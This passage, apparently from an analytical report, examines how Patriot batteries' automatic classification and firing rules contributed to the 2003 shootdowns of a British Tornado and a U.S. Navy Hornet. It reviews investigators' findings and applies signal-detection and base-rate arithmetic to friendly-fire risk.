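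A ranking helps little unless the crew also knows how long it can wait to launch. According to Bertuccelli, the display can show where an interceptor would meet the target if launched now. Suppose a track is 30 kilometers away and flying toward the battery at 300 meters per second. As in the earlier example of a ship, the interceptor averages 900 meters per second and must meet the target at least 5 kilometers from the battery. The interceptor takes 5.6 seconds to fly 5 kilometers, and the target covers 1.7 kilometers in that time. The crew must launch before the target comes within 6.7 kilometers, so it has about 78 seconds.

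Operators have some ways to stop a shot. They can override the automatic mode, and Hawley (2017) notes in *Patriot Wars* that they can abort a missile in flight. The 1987 manual also describes a switch that turns off the radar, which destroys any of the battery's missiles in the air. The battery also loses its tracks, so a crew expecting more attackers would have a strong reason not to use the switch.

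### Aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile

The scoring system mainly helps the computer identify whose aircraft it is tracking. Once Patriot also had to defend against ballistic missiles, the computer had to classify each track by type of object as well. The 1987 manual lists identification but not classification among the radar's functions. The *Patriot Air Defense System* chapter lists both, with classification first.

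According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Tornado inquiry, Patriot recognizes hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Because a friendly airplane can also fail to reply, Patriot has to rely mainly on the flight profile to tell the two apart.

The profile is good evidence for identifying a ballistic missile. The missile's rocket burns only early in the flight, as the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) explains, and the missile then follows a ballistic path. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees that lands *R* meters away rises to *R*/4 meters and stays in the air for √(2*R*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is 9.8 meters per second squared. For a range of 300 kilometers, this gives a flight of about four minutes, a peak of 75 kilometers and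 a starting speed of about 1,700 meters per second. An ordinary military airplane cannot fly that high or that fast.

This makes it unlikely that the computer will misclassify a well-tracked airplane as a ballistic missile. But the track may be false. Bertuccelli describes "ghosting", in which fictitious targets appear on the operators' displays. A ghost can have the profile of a ballistic missile, so a rule about trajectories would not exclude it.

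Cruise missiles are harder to tell from airplanes, since they have similar engines and can fly at low altitude. The Army groups the two as "air-breathing" threats. A battery that waited to be certain about every object that flew like an airplane would sometimes let a cruise missile through.

Anti-radiation missiles pose a different problem because the main sign of one is that it is heading for the radar. Suppose the track in the earlier example is a jet that will pass one kilometer to the side of the battery. At a distance of 30 kilometers, its course differs by only about 2 degrees from that of a missile aimed at the radar. By 6.7 kilometers, the last point at which the crew can fire, the difference has grown to nearly 9 degrees. Waiting for this better evidence to reach the computer uses almost all of the crew's 78 seconds. Speed and rate of descent can help, but only if the criteria are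 narrow enough to exclude a fast jet coming in to land.

The classification matters because each class has its own firing procedure and permission rules. If the computer classifies a silent jet as an aircraft, the battery normally needs an order from a higher headquarters to engage it. If it classifies the jet as an anti-radiation missile, the self-defense exception applies. If it classifies a track as a ballistic missile, a battery set to fire automatically at such missiles can launch without a further order.

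### How automatic fire became the default

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who started working on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from an engineer at its main contractor that the firing logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard. Safeguard was an American system of the 1970s built for a very different task, shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. After an operator gave the go-ahead, its computer ran most of the battle.

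Hawley considers that reasonable for Safeguard, because a country under nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error to stop the first missiles. Patriot works lower in the atmosphere, where there are more objects and their identities are less certain. Early studies that Hawley worked on supported the argument that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the firing logic was "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. Hawley writes that when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode at all.

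That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds, a type of ballistic missile. Under the 1987 rules, their weapons hold against aircraft would have prevented all automatic fire. The Army must therefore have found a way to treat aircraft and ballistic missiles differently, although the public manuals do not explain how. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in automatic mode during the war, which people attributed to classification and identification errors. Hawley believes the Army came home too confident in the system.

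According to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002. They quote its explanation that once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile, engagement decisions and the time to make them "are very limited". They also cite a 2005 review in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster.

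The reason Kahn and colleagues quote applies to ballistic missiles and is a weaker argument for automatic fire at aircraft. By 2003 the Army seems to have separated the two in practice, since Hawley describes batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode" during the invasion of Iraq. An automatic default for ballistic missiles alone would be easier to justify than one for all targets, but it would protect friendly aircraft only when the computer classified its tracks correctly.

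### Why the best setting depends on the target

The main reason to let the computer fire at ballistic missiles is that there is so little time. Hawley says the engagement is both too fast and too complex for a person to control each step. Hawley still supports a high level of automation against large missile raids, and warns that operators can trust the machine too little as well as too much.

A launch at a real ballistic missile is also unlikely to be a mistake, because a friendly one would rarely be coming toward the battery. The worst likely result of an unnecessary shot is a wasted interceptor and some falling debris. With aircraft, friends may far outnumber enemies, and a wrong shot can kill a crew. Aircraft also allow more time, which a controller may be able to use to reach the pilot by radio or find the flight on a schedule. The computer's score would not include this information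 unless someone changed the label.

Semi-automatic fire at aircraft also has a drawback, because the same setting could slow the response to a low-flying cruise missile. An intermediate setting might reduce that delay, for instance by requiring approval only when the evidence is mixed. Hawley's main criticism of Patriot's automatic mode is that it was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence the computer's decisions during an engagement.

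After the Tornado shootdown, commanders improvised a human check on automatic firing. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This gave people a second look at each target. But if the computer already had an eligible target, an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire, and confusion over this contributed to the second shootdown.

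### What has changed since 2003

The largest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and required its own approval for each engagement. Hawley considered the rule impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to ask, and wrote that it effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The results in Iraq provide little evidence about whether the rule was good, because no more ballistic missiles came.

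In 2017 Hawley reported that similar limits were still in place and that the Army had added oversight to the steps leading to a launch. The Army had also accepted that the system could be wrong and taught crews how to question its labels. These changes increased human scrutiny of the labels before a launch but did not necessarily make the labels more accurate.

Army guidance on the labels has also changed. The Army recommended a trajectory test for ballistic missiles in its 2020 air defense manual, but the scoring criteria in the 1987 manual do not include it.

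The Army's newer command system, the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), replaces Patriot's own control stations with common ones that can use several kinds of radar and launcher, so a crew no longer has to depend on a single battery's radar. This should help most against false tracks, because interference that causes them on one radar may not affect a radar elsewhere. It should help less with a friendly jet whose transponder has failed, because every radar in the network would detect the jet but none could determine why it wasn't replying. Sharing tracks also allows a wrong label to reach more crews, unless one of them has separate evidence and the authority to correct it.

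Some of the most important details are still secret. The 1987 manual refers readers to a classified volume for the point values, and the 1997 manual refers them to another for Patriot's capabilities. The public manuals do not give the speeds, angles and rates of descent that separate an anti-radiation missile from an airplane. Outside analysts can explain why Patriot might classify a friendly jet as an anti-radiation missile, but they need an accident report to learn that it did.

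## What investigators found about the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

### The Tornado

The fullest public account of how Patriot mistook a friendly jet for a missile comes from Britain. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 as it returned from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Accounts give both March 22 and March 23 because it was still March 22 by Greenwich time. The Tornado was the second of a returning pair and had just begun its descent, at 17,938 feet (about 5.5 kilometers).

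A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence, a symbol on their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly toward them. The battery challenged the track by IFF and got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defense.

An RAF Board of Inquiry investigated in parallel with the U.S. Army. The board had the jet's data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from both countries. Its summary, which the Ministry released in May 2004, lists eight contributing factors without ranking them. A junior defense minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin 2004).

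The criteria Patriot's computer used to classify a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it started down toward its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might have missed a missile that nobody knew Iraq had, but the board evidently accepted that risk.

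The board found that the rules of engagement for self-defense were "not robust enough" to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile.

**Firing doctrine and training.** The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew were fully trained, but on generic threats, with little attention to the weapons Iraq had or to recognizing false alarms. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but it did not publish how long they would have had to wait. A few seconds would have been a modest demand, but if they had waited most of the minute and the missile had been real, they could have lost the radar.

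The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. As a result, they lacked the shared picture of the airspace that a battalion normally supplies. The board thought this wider picture would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

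The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board suspected that the battery's isolation had made the codes harder to get, and concluded that their absence made the accident more likely. However, if the jet's whole transponder had failed, it could not have answered in Mode 1 either, and the missing codes would have made no difference.

Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 transponder before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the jet answered any IFF challenge during the mission. The board ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off. It therefore inferred that the most likely explanation was a power supply failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning.

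The crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning to the base. The people who wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. If they had, the jet might have taken a different route. A separate procedure covered aircraft with a failed IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew the IFF had failed. The board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading and counted them as the eighth factor.

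These findings replaced earlier accounts that placed more blame on the airmen. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed reports that the Tornado missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft and carried a beacon that could not communicate with the air defense system. Other news accounts said the crew had failed to turn on their IFF.

The RAF commander who reviewed the findings recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. The RAF also sped up the introduction of a successor IFF system, according to Space War's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown*. These changes should reduce the number of friendly aircraft that fail to answer IFF queries, but they don't change how Patriot treats an aircraft that doesn't answer, which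 was for the U.S. Army to fix.

U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, announced its conclusion the same week. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within existing procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes. "Perceived" refers to what the crew believed, so Central Command's finding clears the soldiers but does not show that the rules they followed were adequate.

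### The F-16

On March 24, about 30 miles south of Najaf, an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery, damaging its radar but hurting no one. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* quoted a Central Command spokesman who said the battery's radar had locked on to the jet. He called the incident "separate and distinct" from the loss of the Tornado and denied that it showed a failure in Patriot's ability to tell friend from foe.

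The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that the Patriot battery had locked on to an F-16 in preparation for firing. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing, told the newspaper that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking the jet but may have thought the radar was Iraqi. According to Government Executive, the crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover, and its radar had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy.

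If that is right, nobody was at the consoles to correct the label or use the crew's power to veto a launch. But the battery did not fire, and the public accounts do not establish that it would have. Its weapons control order may have prevented automatic fire at aircraft, or the F-16's missile may have arrived first.

The pilot's mistake resembled the one that killed the Tornado crew. In both cases, people who believed they were under attack fired at an ally based on a sensor reading. The incident also showed how easily an anti-radiation missile can disable a Patriot battery, the danger the self-defense rule is meant to counter.

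### The Hornet

The third incident followed earlier problems with Patriot's displays. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) is a Texas television reporter's account of several weeks with a Patriot battalion, the 5th Battalion of the 52nd Air Defense Artillery, before and during the invasion. In Kuwait, the battalion's displays repeatedly showed ballistic missiles that did not exist, and sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations center and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

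Soldiers sent daily reports of the false tracks to higher command. Raytheon's training simulator could not reproduce them. An Army briefing mistakenly posted on a public website later showed that a Patriot battery in Jordan had met the same problem before the invasion, and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18C Hornet back toward the carrier *Kitty Hawk* after a bombing mission, together with a second Hornet. The battalion had by then moved up to the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint on the way to Baghdad where intelligence officers had predicted chemical missile attacks. Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarized Central Command's account of what happened next:

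1. A Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command center.
2. The command center designated the jet's path as a missile track.
3. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile. It concluded that the missile was heading for itself and the troops it was defending.
4. The operators at all three sites grew "increasingly confident" that they were following the same hostile missile.

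Two Patriot missiles then destroyed the jet. According to White's father, cited in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, White radioed that he saw the missiles launch, and they hit in less than 10 seconds.

The growing confidence would have been reasonable if the three sites had reached their conclusions independently, but they probably had not. The command center was working from the first battery's report, and both batteries used the same type of radar and software. Agreement adds little evidence when one cause can produce the same error each time, as with repeated IFF challenges to a dead transponder. The soldiers had also seen false tracks for weeks, and Riggs's sources said this one was unlike any of them. It had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position.

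According to CNA (2018), a report from a research center that works for the Navy, an E-3 radar plane was tracking both Hornets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknowns, and did not match its tracks with the E-3's. It then misclassified White's jet as a ballistic missile. Larry Lewis, who wrote the report, had briefed the Defense Science Board's inquiry on Patriot's performance in 2003 and 2004.

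### Why the new safeguard failed

By April 2, commanders had added the human check described earlier, and the launchers were on standby. The tactical director at the battalion's command center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and already had an eligible target, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

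The safeguard therefore worked only if someone checked the target before the order. According to CNA, the operator did not examine the track information before giving the order and had not been monitoring the available evidence that the jets were friendly. Central Command's summary, quoted by NBC News Clone, adds that soldiers violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status" but does not specify which procedures.

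Riggs reports that pressing a tab on the console would have brought up more data on the track, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an airplane. The missiles launched before anyone could check. Accounts differ on what the crews were looking at, so it is unclear whether checking would have saved White.

CNA and the Washington Post describe a real jet that the system misclassified, in which case the jet's speed might have exposed the mistake. Hawley instead describes a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. In his account, the interceptor flew toward a ballistic missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker and found the Hornet. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft. A false track could have shown a missile's speed as well as its symbol, so checking the data might only have made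 the crew more certain. An IFF challenge would not have helped much either, because a false track has no transponder to reply.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), offered a theory that combines the two. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), he suggested that batteries positioned close together had picked up each other's radar signals, creating false targets that the computers then associated with real aircraft. He also thought the interceptors' homing was faulty, because they had made large course corrections to reach jets far from the paths of their supposed targets. Hawley's account would explain such a correction in the Hornet's case without a fault, since the seeker was searching for a target. Neither the Army nor Raytheon gave the magazine a technical explanation, and Postol was not part of the investigation.

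That same night, another battery about 100 miles to the south saw the second Hornet's classification change from unknown to ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the jet returned safely. They were farther back and had more time. This suggests that the data could reveal at least some of these errors.

Riggs's account needs some care because it relies on unnamed sources for the shootdown, which happened after the news team had left the battery. Riggs also writes in one place that the Tornado appeared on Patriot's display as a ballistic missile and in another that it appeared as a cruise missile. The British board found that it appeared as neither. But on the Hornet, Riggs's account of the order and the automatic launch closely matches those of Hawley and CNA, who had better access.

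### Did a person or the computer fire?

The accounts of the two shootdowns use different words for the batteries' modes and for what the soldiers did.

| Source | Tornado | Hornet |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | The crew "launched the missile" | Not covered |
| American Forces Press Service | The crew fired in perceived self-defense | Not covered |
| Hawley | A permissible self-defense engagement | Automatic mode for ballistic missiles; readying the launchers set off the launch |
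| CNA | Not covered | An operator ordered a switch to "operate", and the system fired seconds later |
| Riggs | Mode not given | An officer ordered launchers to "operate", which led to an automated launch |
| Washington Post | Mode not given | The command center ordered the launch of two missiles |
| NBC News Clone | Mode not given | The command center ordered the battery to "launch status" |
| Breaking Defense | Automatic mode | Automatic mode, with launchers on standby until the order |

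The sources on the Hornet shootdown disagree less than they appear to. The Washington Post and NBC News Clone both reported on the same Central Command summary. The sentence NBC News Clone quotes from it describes an order to reach launch status, followed by the launch of two missiles. The Post seems to have shortened this to an order to launch. Hawley, CNA and Riggs all describe a person readying the launchers and the system then firing by itself, which is consistent with the quoted summary.

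The director's intention is less certain. Hawley, who later led the Army's study of human error in the shootdowns, writes that the director did not mean to fire. But if Riggs is right that the battery farther south had orders to launch at the second Hornet, someone in the chain of command wanted to shoot. The two orders may have come from different people or at different times.

The official accounts of the Tornado shootdown all describe people deciding to fire. The British board wrote that the crew had a minute to decide whether to engage and might have "delayed firing". That wording would be odd if the system fired unless someone stopped it. Breaking Defense, however, states that the batteries were in automatic mode. Hawley's description of the later safeguard also suggests this, since it says the safeguard let the system "remain" in that mode.

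Both versions could be true. If the battery was in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, as Hawley says the batteries were in April, a person would still have had to fire at a track classified as an anti-radiation missile. That is the most likely reading, but no public document confirms it. It is well established that the crew had about a minute to change the outcome.

Whether a person or the computer fired affects which remedy makes sense. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado pressed the button, turning off automatic mode would not have saved the jet, because a person had already approved the shot based on the computer's label. In the Hornet case, a battery in semi-automatic mode would have waited for a separate order to fire, and even a few more seconds might have given someone time to look at the data.

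### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board (2005) examined Patriot's performance across the whole war and published a short summary of its classified report. It judged the missile defense a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The system had no assigned role against aircraft, only a self-defense role against anti-radiation missiles. The crews thought they were shooting at missiles, which answers Coyle's question to the Los Angeles Times about why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the sky.

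The board counted the F-16 incident as a third fratricide, and identified three shortfalls:

- Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board could not understand why the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. It recommended repairing Mode 4 and adding other protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.
- Patriot, the radar planes and Aegis ships did not reliably share tracks or work out which ones belonged to the same object. A battery could be "very much alone", and in some cases even its link to the battalion was weak.
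- Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks, and were a poor match for a war in which friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The lack of shared information is the explanation with the best support, because detailed accounts of both shootdowns describe it. The battery that shot down the Tornado had almost no information from outside sources. The battalion involved in the Hornet shootdown had access to a correct identification from the E-3 but did not connect it to the track on its screens. Extra equipment would have helped the battery most, while the battalion needed software or people to match the data it already had.

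IFF failure is a better explanation for the Tornado shootdown than for the Hornet shootdown, but the British board blamed a fault in that one Tornado rather than poor Mode 4 performance in general. Safe corridors might have protected both jets. CNA's list of missed opportunities to prevent White's death includes the failure to set up return corridors, the decision to place Patriots in the Karbala Gap, and the failure to consult higher headquarters before the launch.

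For the third shortfall, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. The shootdowns show why those supporting changes matter, because people were already involved in both. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and the authority to hold fire, but it had little outside information with which to question the label. The battalion involved in the Hornet shootdown had a safeguard that required a human order, but nobody looked at the available information in time to question the label.

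The board also acknowledged that the incidents involved complex chains of events and that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

### A systems-safety reanalysis

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) reexamines the Tornado's loss a decade later, using a method from the thesis's supervisor, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. Her method treats safety as a problem of control, in which each level of an organization should enforce limits on the level below and needs accurate feedback to do so. The analyst asks which limits nobody enforced, why the decisions made sense to the people who made them, and where someone's understanding of the situation stopped matching reality. Many other accident investigations trace a chain of failures and stop when they reach a broken part or a person who made a mistake.

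McCarthy applied this to seven levels, from the battery and the aircraft up to the combined headquarters in Qatar. The Tornado's crew believed their IFF was working. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming and that Mode 4 would identify any friendly aircraft. Battalion headquarters may have believed the same about Mode 4 when it let the battery operate without a data link. Staff at the air base believed that one ground test was enough and that the pilots would learn of any fault that developed later.

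McCarthy's account shifts attention from the crew's last minute to earlier events. It attributes the battery's isolation to a deliberate decision to protect troops from missiles while the battery's equipment was in transit. That left one working means of recognizing friendly aircraft, and nobody above the battery seems to have asked what would happen if it failed. McCarthy also asks why no controller noticed at any point in the mission that the Tornado was not answering, a question the Ministry's summary leaves open.

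Some of the recommendations go further than the British ones. McCarthy proposed that someone other than the ground crew who loaded the IFF codes verify them, because a person checking with the same wrong codes would find no error. Another proposal would require a battery to meet certain conditions before operating alone, such as having every IFF mode working.

The thesis took its facts from the public summaries by the Ministry and the Defense Science Board, so it offers a new interpretation but no new evidence. However, it describes the Tornado as making a "combat landing", staying high and then diving toward the runway, whereas the Ministry says only that the jet had just begun to descend. It also states that the battalion could have told the crew by radio to narrow the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and that the crew could have typed in the changes. Neither summary mentions this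 option, which would make the battalion's failure more serious.

McCarthy also recommends that crews learn to classify targets independently of the computer, which would have been difficult for a crew that got almost all its information about the Tornado from that computer. The method is also less useful for ranking weaknesses than for finding them. McCarthy found inadequate controls at all seven levels, but the analysis does not show which would have been most worth fixing first.

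### What the inquiries can prove about cause

The investigators established beyond serious doubt that Patriot missiles destroyed both aircraft. Their other causal findings are claims about what would have happened if something had been different, and these vary in strength.

The British board's firmest claim about what would have changed the outcome is that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement. This follows from Patriot's design, because a valid encrypted reply marks a track as friendly. The finding that a delay would "probably" have led to reclassification is somewhat weaker, because it depends on the path the jet would have flown and when that path would have stopped meeting the criteria. The weakest claim is that a wider picture of the airspace would have helped the crew recognize the jet. It is a prediction about people, and the battalion crew involved in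 the Hornet shootdown had a wider picture and still made the mistake.

Several of these findings can be true together. The Tornado might have survived if its transponder had worked, the firing criteria had been tighter, the Patriot crew had waited longer or the aircraft had taken a different route. Assigning each factor a share of the accident makes little sense, and the transponder's failure does not mean that the criteria didn't matter.

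Investigators also can't tell from one accident how much a factor raises the risk. They would need to know how often isolated batteries tracked silent friendly jets and did not fire. Riggs describes a similar case. The day after White's death, the battery that had fired saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its display at once. It had lost contact with the command center and had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. This suggests that trust had made a difference the night before. But the officers may also have held fire because fifteen simultaneous missiles are less believable than one, and because they had just learned how serious a mistake could be.

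The evidence on the Hornet is also weakened by missing data because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. Investigators had other sources, but they had to rely more on the memories of soldiers who knew by then that they had killed a pilot. This may be why public accounts still disagree about whether the crews saw a misclassified jet or a false track. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary, which did not explain how operators had mistaken a plane for a missile.

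Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought hindsight made the mistake look easier to avoid than it was. If White's father was right about the timing, the director had less than 10 seconds to realize that the missiles were flying toward a friendly jet and abort them. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

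Hawley considers the shootdowns predictable, and had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about the dangers of relying on automation in air defense. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later said the paper had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in the war. The paper gives Hawley's view more support than hindsight alone would, but it can't show what a particular crew was thinking in 2003.

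Several investigators nevertheless pointed to excessive trust. Aviation Week's *Tornado shoot-down lesson* quotes a warning from one of the inquiries that operators "must never allow themselves to become overly reliant" on their machines. The British board showed that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to trust the system, but not that they trusted it more than their evidence justified, because the computer's label, the approaching track and the silent IFF all suggested a threat and they had almost nothing else to consult. The case for automation bias is stronger with the Hornet, where correct information was available but, according to CNA, the operator had not been monitoring it.

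## What arithmetic shows when friendly aircraft outnumber threats

The investigators explained two errors, but two accidents are too few to estimate reliably how often to expect more. Their frequency depends partly on how many friendly aircraft a system tracks for each real threat. Statisticians call the share of threats among all tracked objects the base rate. When it is very low, even an accurate rule can direct most of its shots at friendly aircraft.

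Suppose a rule fires at every enemy missile and at one in a thousand friendly flights. In a war with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, it would fire 50 times, and 41 of those shots would be at friendly aircraft. With 41,000 missiles and the same number of friendly flights, it would still fire at 41 friendly aircraft, but those would make up only about one in a thousand of its shots.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

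Signal detection theory describes how a person or machine answers a yes-or-no question from uncertain evidence. Each decision has one of four outcomes. The counts below treat Patriot's 2003 campaign as a series of such decisions, one for each coalition flight and one for each ballistic missile that threatened an area Patriot was defending.

| Outcome | Meaning for a firing rule | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
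| Hit | Fires at an enemy missile | 9 |
| Miss | Does not fire at an enemy missile | 0 |
| False alarm | Fires at a friendly aircraft | 2 |
| Correct rejection | Does not fire at a friendly aircraft | 40,998 |

A "hit" here means a correct decision to fire, whether or not the interceptor strikes its target.

As Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory*, the observer in effect combines all the evidence into one number and answers "yes" if it exceeds a threshold. Threats usually score higher than friends, but the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms, and raising it produces fewer of both. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires evidence that separates the groups better.

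### Why 18 percent and 0.005 percent are both correct

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were the shootdowns of the Tornado and the Hornet, so 18 percent of the engagements were fratricides. The general in charge of Fort Bliss, where the Army trained its air defenders, considered that rate unacceptable and asked for a study of the operators. As a share of 41,000 flights, however, the two shootdowns were about 0.005 percent.

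The first figure is the chance that the target was friendly, given that Patriot fired. It matters to an officer deciding how far to trust a recommendation to shoot. The second is the chance that Patriot shot down a flight, given that the flight was friendly, which matters more to a pilot. Bayes' rule connects them:

share of shots at friends = (false-alarm rate × friends) ÷ (false-alarm rate × friends + hit rate × threats)

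With the same false-alarm rate and 900 missiles instead of nine, the share would fall from 18 percent to 0.2 percent. The 18 percent figure depends on the mix of targets in that war as well as on the weapon, so it should not be applied to a war with a different mix.

The same dispute about denominators followed the 1991 Gulf War. *Avoiding Fratricide* reported that friendly fire caused 35 of 148 American combat deaths, or 24 percent. Some analysts preferred to compare the 35 with the 20,000 or more enemy dead, which gives well under 1 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that comparison suited a war whose outcome was in doubt. It preferred the share of friendly casualties for a war in which victory was likely and the main question was how many lives would be lost.

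Both of the 2003 percentages are based on only two shootdowns. If chance alone determined the count, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about one in 170,000 flights to one in 5,700. For the share of engagements, the interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent.

### How rare an error has to be

Suppose a commander wants the expected number of false engagements in a campaign like this one to stay below 0.1, or roughly a one-in-ten chance of losing any aircraft this way. The expected number is the number of flights multiplied by the error rate, so the rate must be below 0.1 ÷ 41,000, or about one in 410,000. The actual rate in 2003 was twenty times that limit.

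That assumes each flight gives the system one chance to make a mistake. The Defense Science Board noted that with 60 Patriot units in the region, the possible observations of friendly aircraft were "in the millions", so even a very improbable failure could kill someone. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and the error rate per observation would have had to be below one in 25 million.

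That target is probably too strict, because mistakes about the same aircraft tend to repeat. A computer that misclassifies a jet with a dead transponder is likely to do so again a few seconds later, and those repeated mistakes can cause the loss of only one jet. Many of the 41,000 flights also never came within range of a Patriot. Excluding them would raise the error rate per exposed flight, but there is no public count of how many to exclude.

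The calculation also uses one average for flights that faced very different risks. The chance of being shot down was far below one in 20,500 for a jet that answered every IFF challenge from a safe corridor, and much higher for a silent jet descending toward a battery. Finding the few situations where most errors occur may therefore help more than improving the average.

### Moving one condition of a rule

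A rule like the invented Aegis one fires at tracks that are fast, low, heading toward the battery and silent to IFF. Suppose one friendly flight in ten is low, one in ten is heading toward the battery, and one in a hundred does not answer IFF. A designer who multiplied these shares would expect one flight in 10,000, or about four in the whole campaign, to meet all three conditions before the computer checked speed.

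Multiplying is correct only if the conditions are independent. If every flight returns to a base beside a Patriot battery, every flight will at some point be both low and heading toward the battery. All 410 silent flights, rather than only four, would then meet the three conditions. Of the 419 low, silent, approaching tracks, 410, or 98 percent, would be friendly. This quantifies the argument in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* that silence alone does not justify firing when most aircraft are friendly.

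The rule then has to distinguish the 410 jets from the missiles by speed. Suppose the jets' speeds follow a bell curve around 250 meters per second and the missiles' around 400, each with a standard deviation of 50. The table shows what happens as the rule's minimum speed for firing changes.

| Minimum speed | Jets fired on, out of 410 | Missiles missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 65 | 2 |
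| 350 m/s | 9 | 16 |
| 400 m/s | Fewer than 1 | 50 |

Raising the minimum speed from 300 to 350 meters per second spares 56 jets but lets through 14 more missiles in every hundred. The other conditions involve the same trade-off, as the altitude ceiling in the Aegis example did. Adding another required condition can never increase false alarms or reduce misses.

Better evidence can reduce both mistaken shots at jets and missed missiles. If the speeds varied half as much, firing at anything faster than 325 meters per second would hit fewer than one jet on average and miss about one missile in 700. The made-up speeds in this example overlap more than the real speeds of jets and ballistic missiles, because ballistic missiles are usually much faster. The example is closer to the problem of telling a jet from a cruise missile or a slow anti-radiation missile.

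### Setting the threshold by odds and costs

No speed limit in the table is best in every war. Landy gives a formula for the threshold that produces the lowest expected loss. In terms of air defense, the system should fire when

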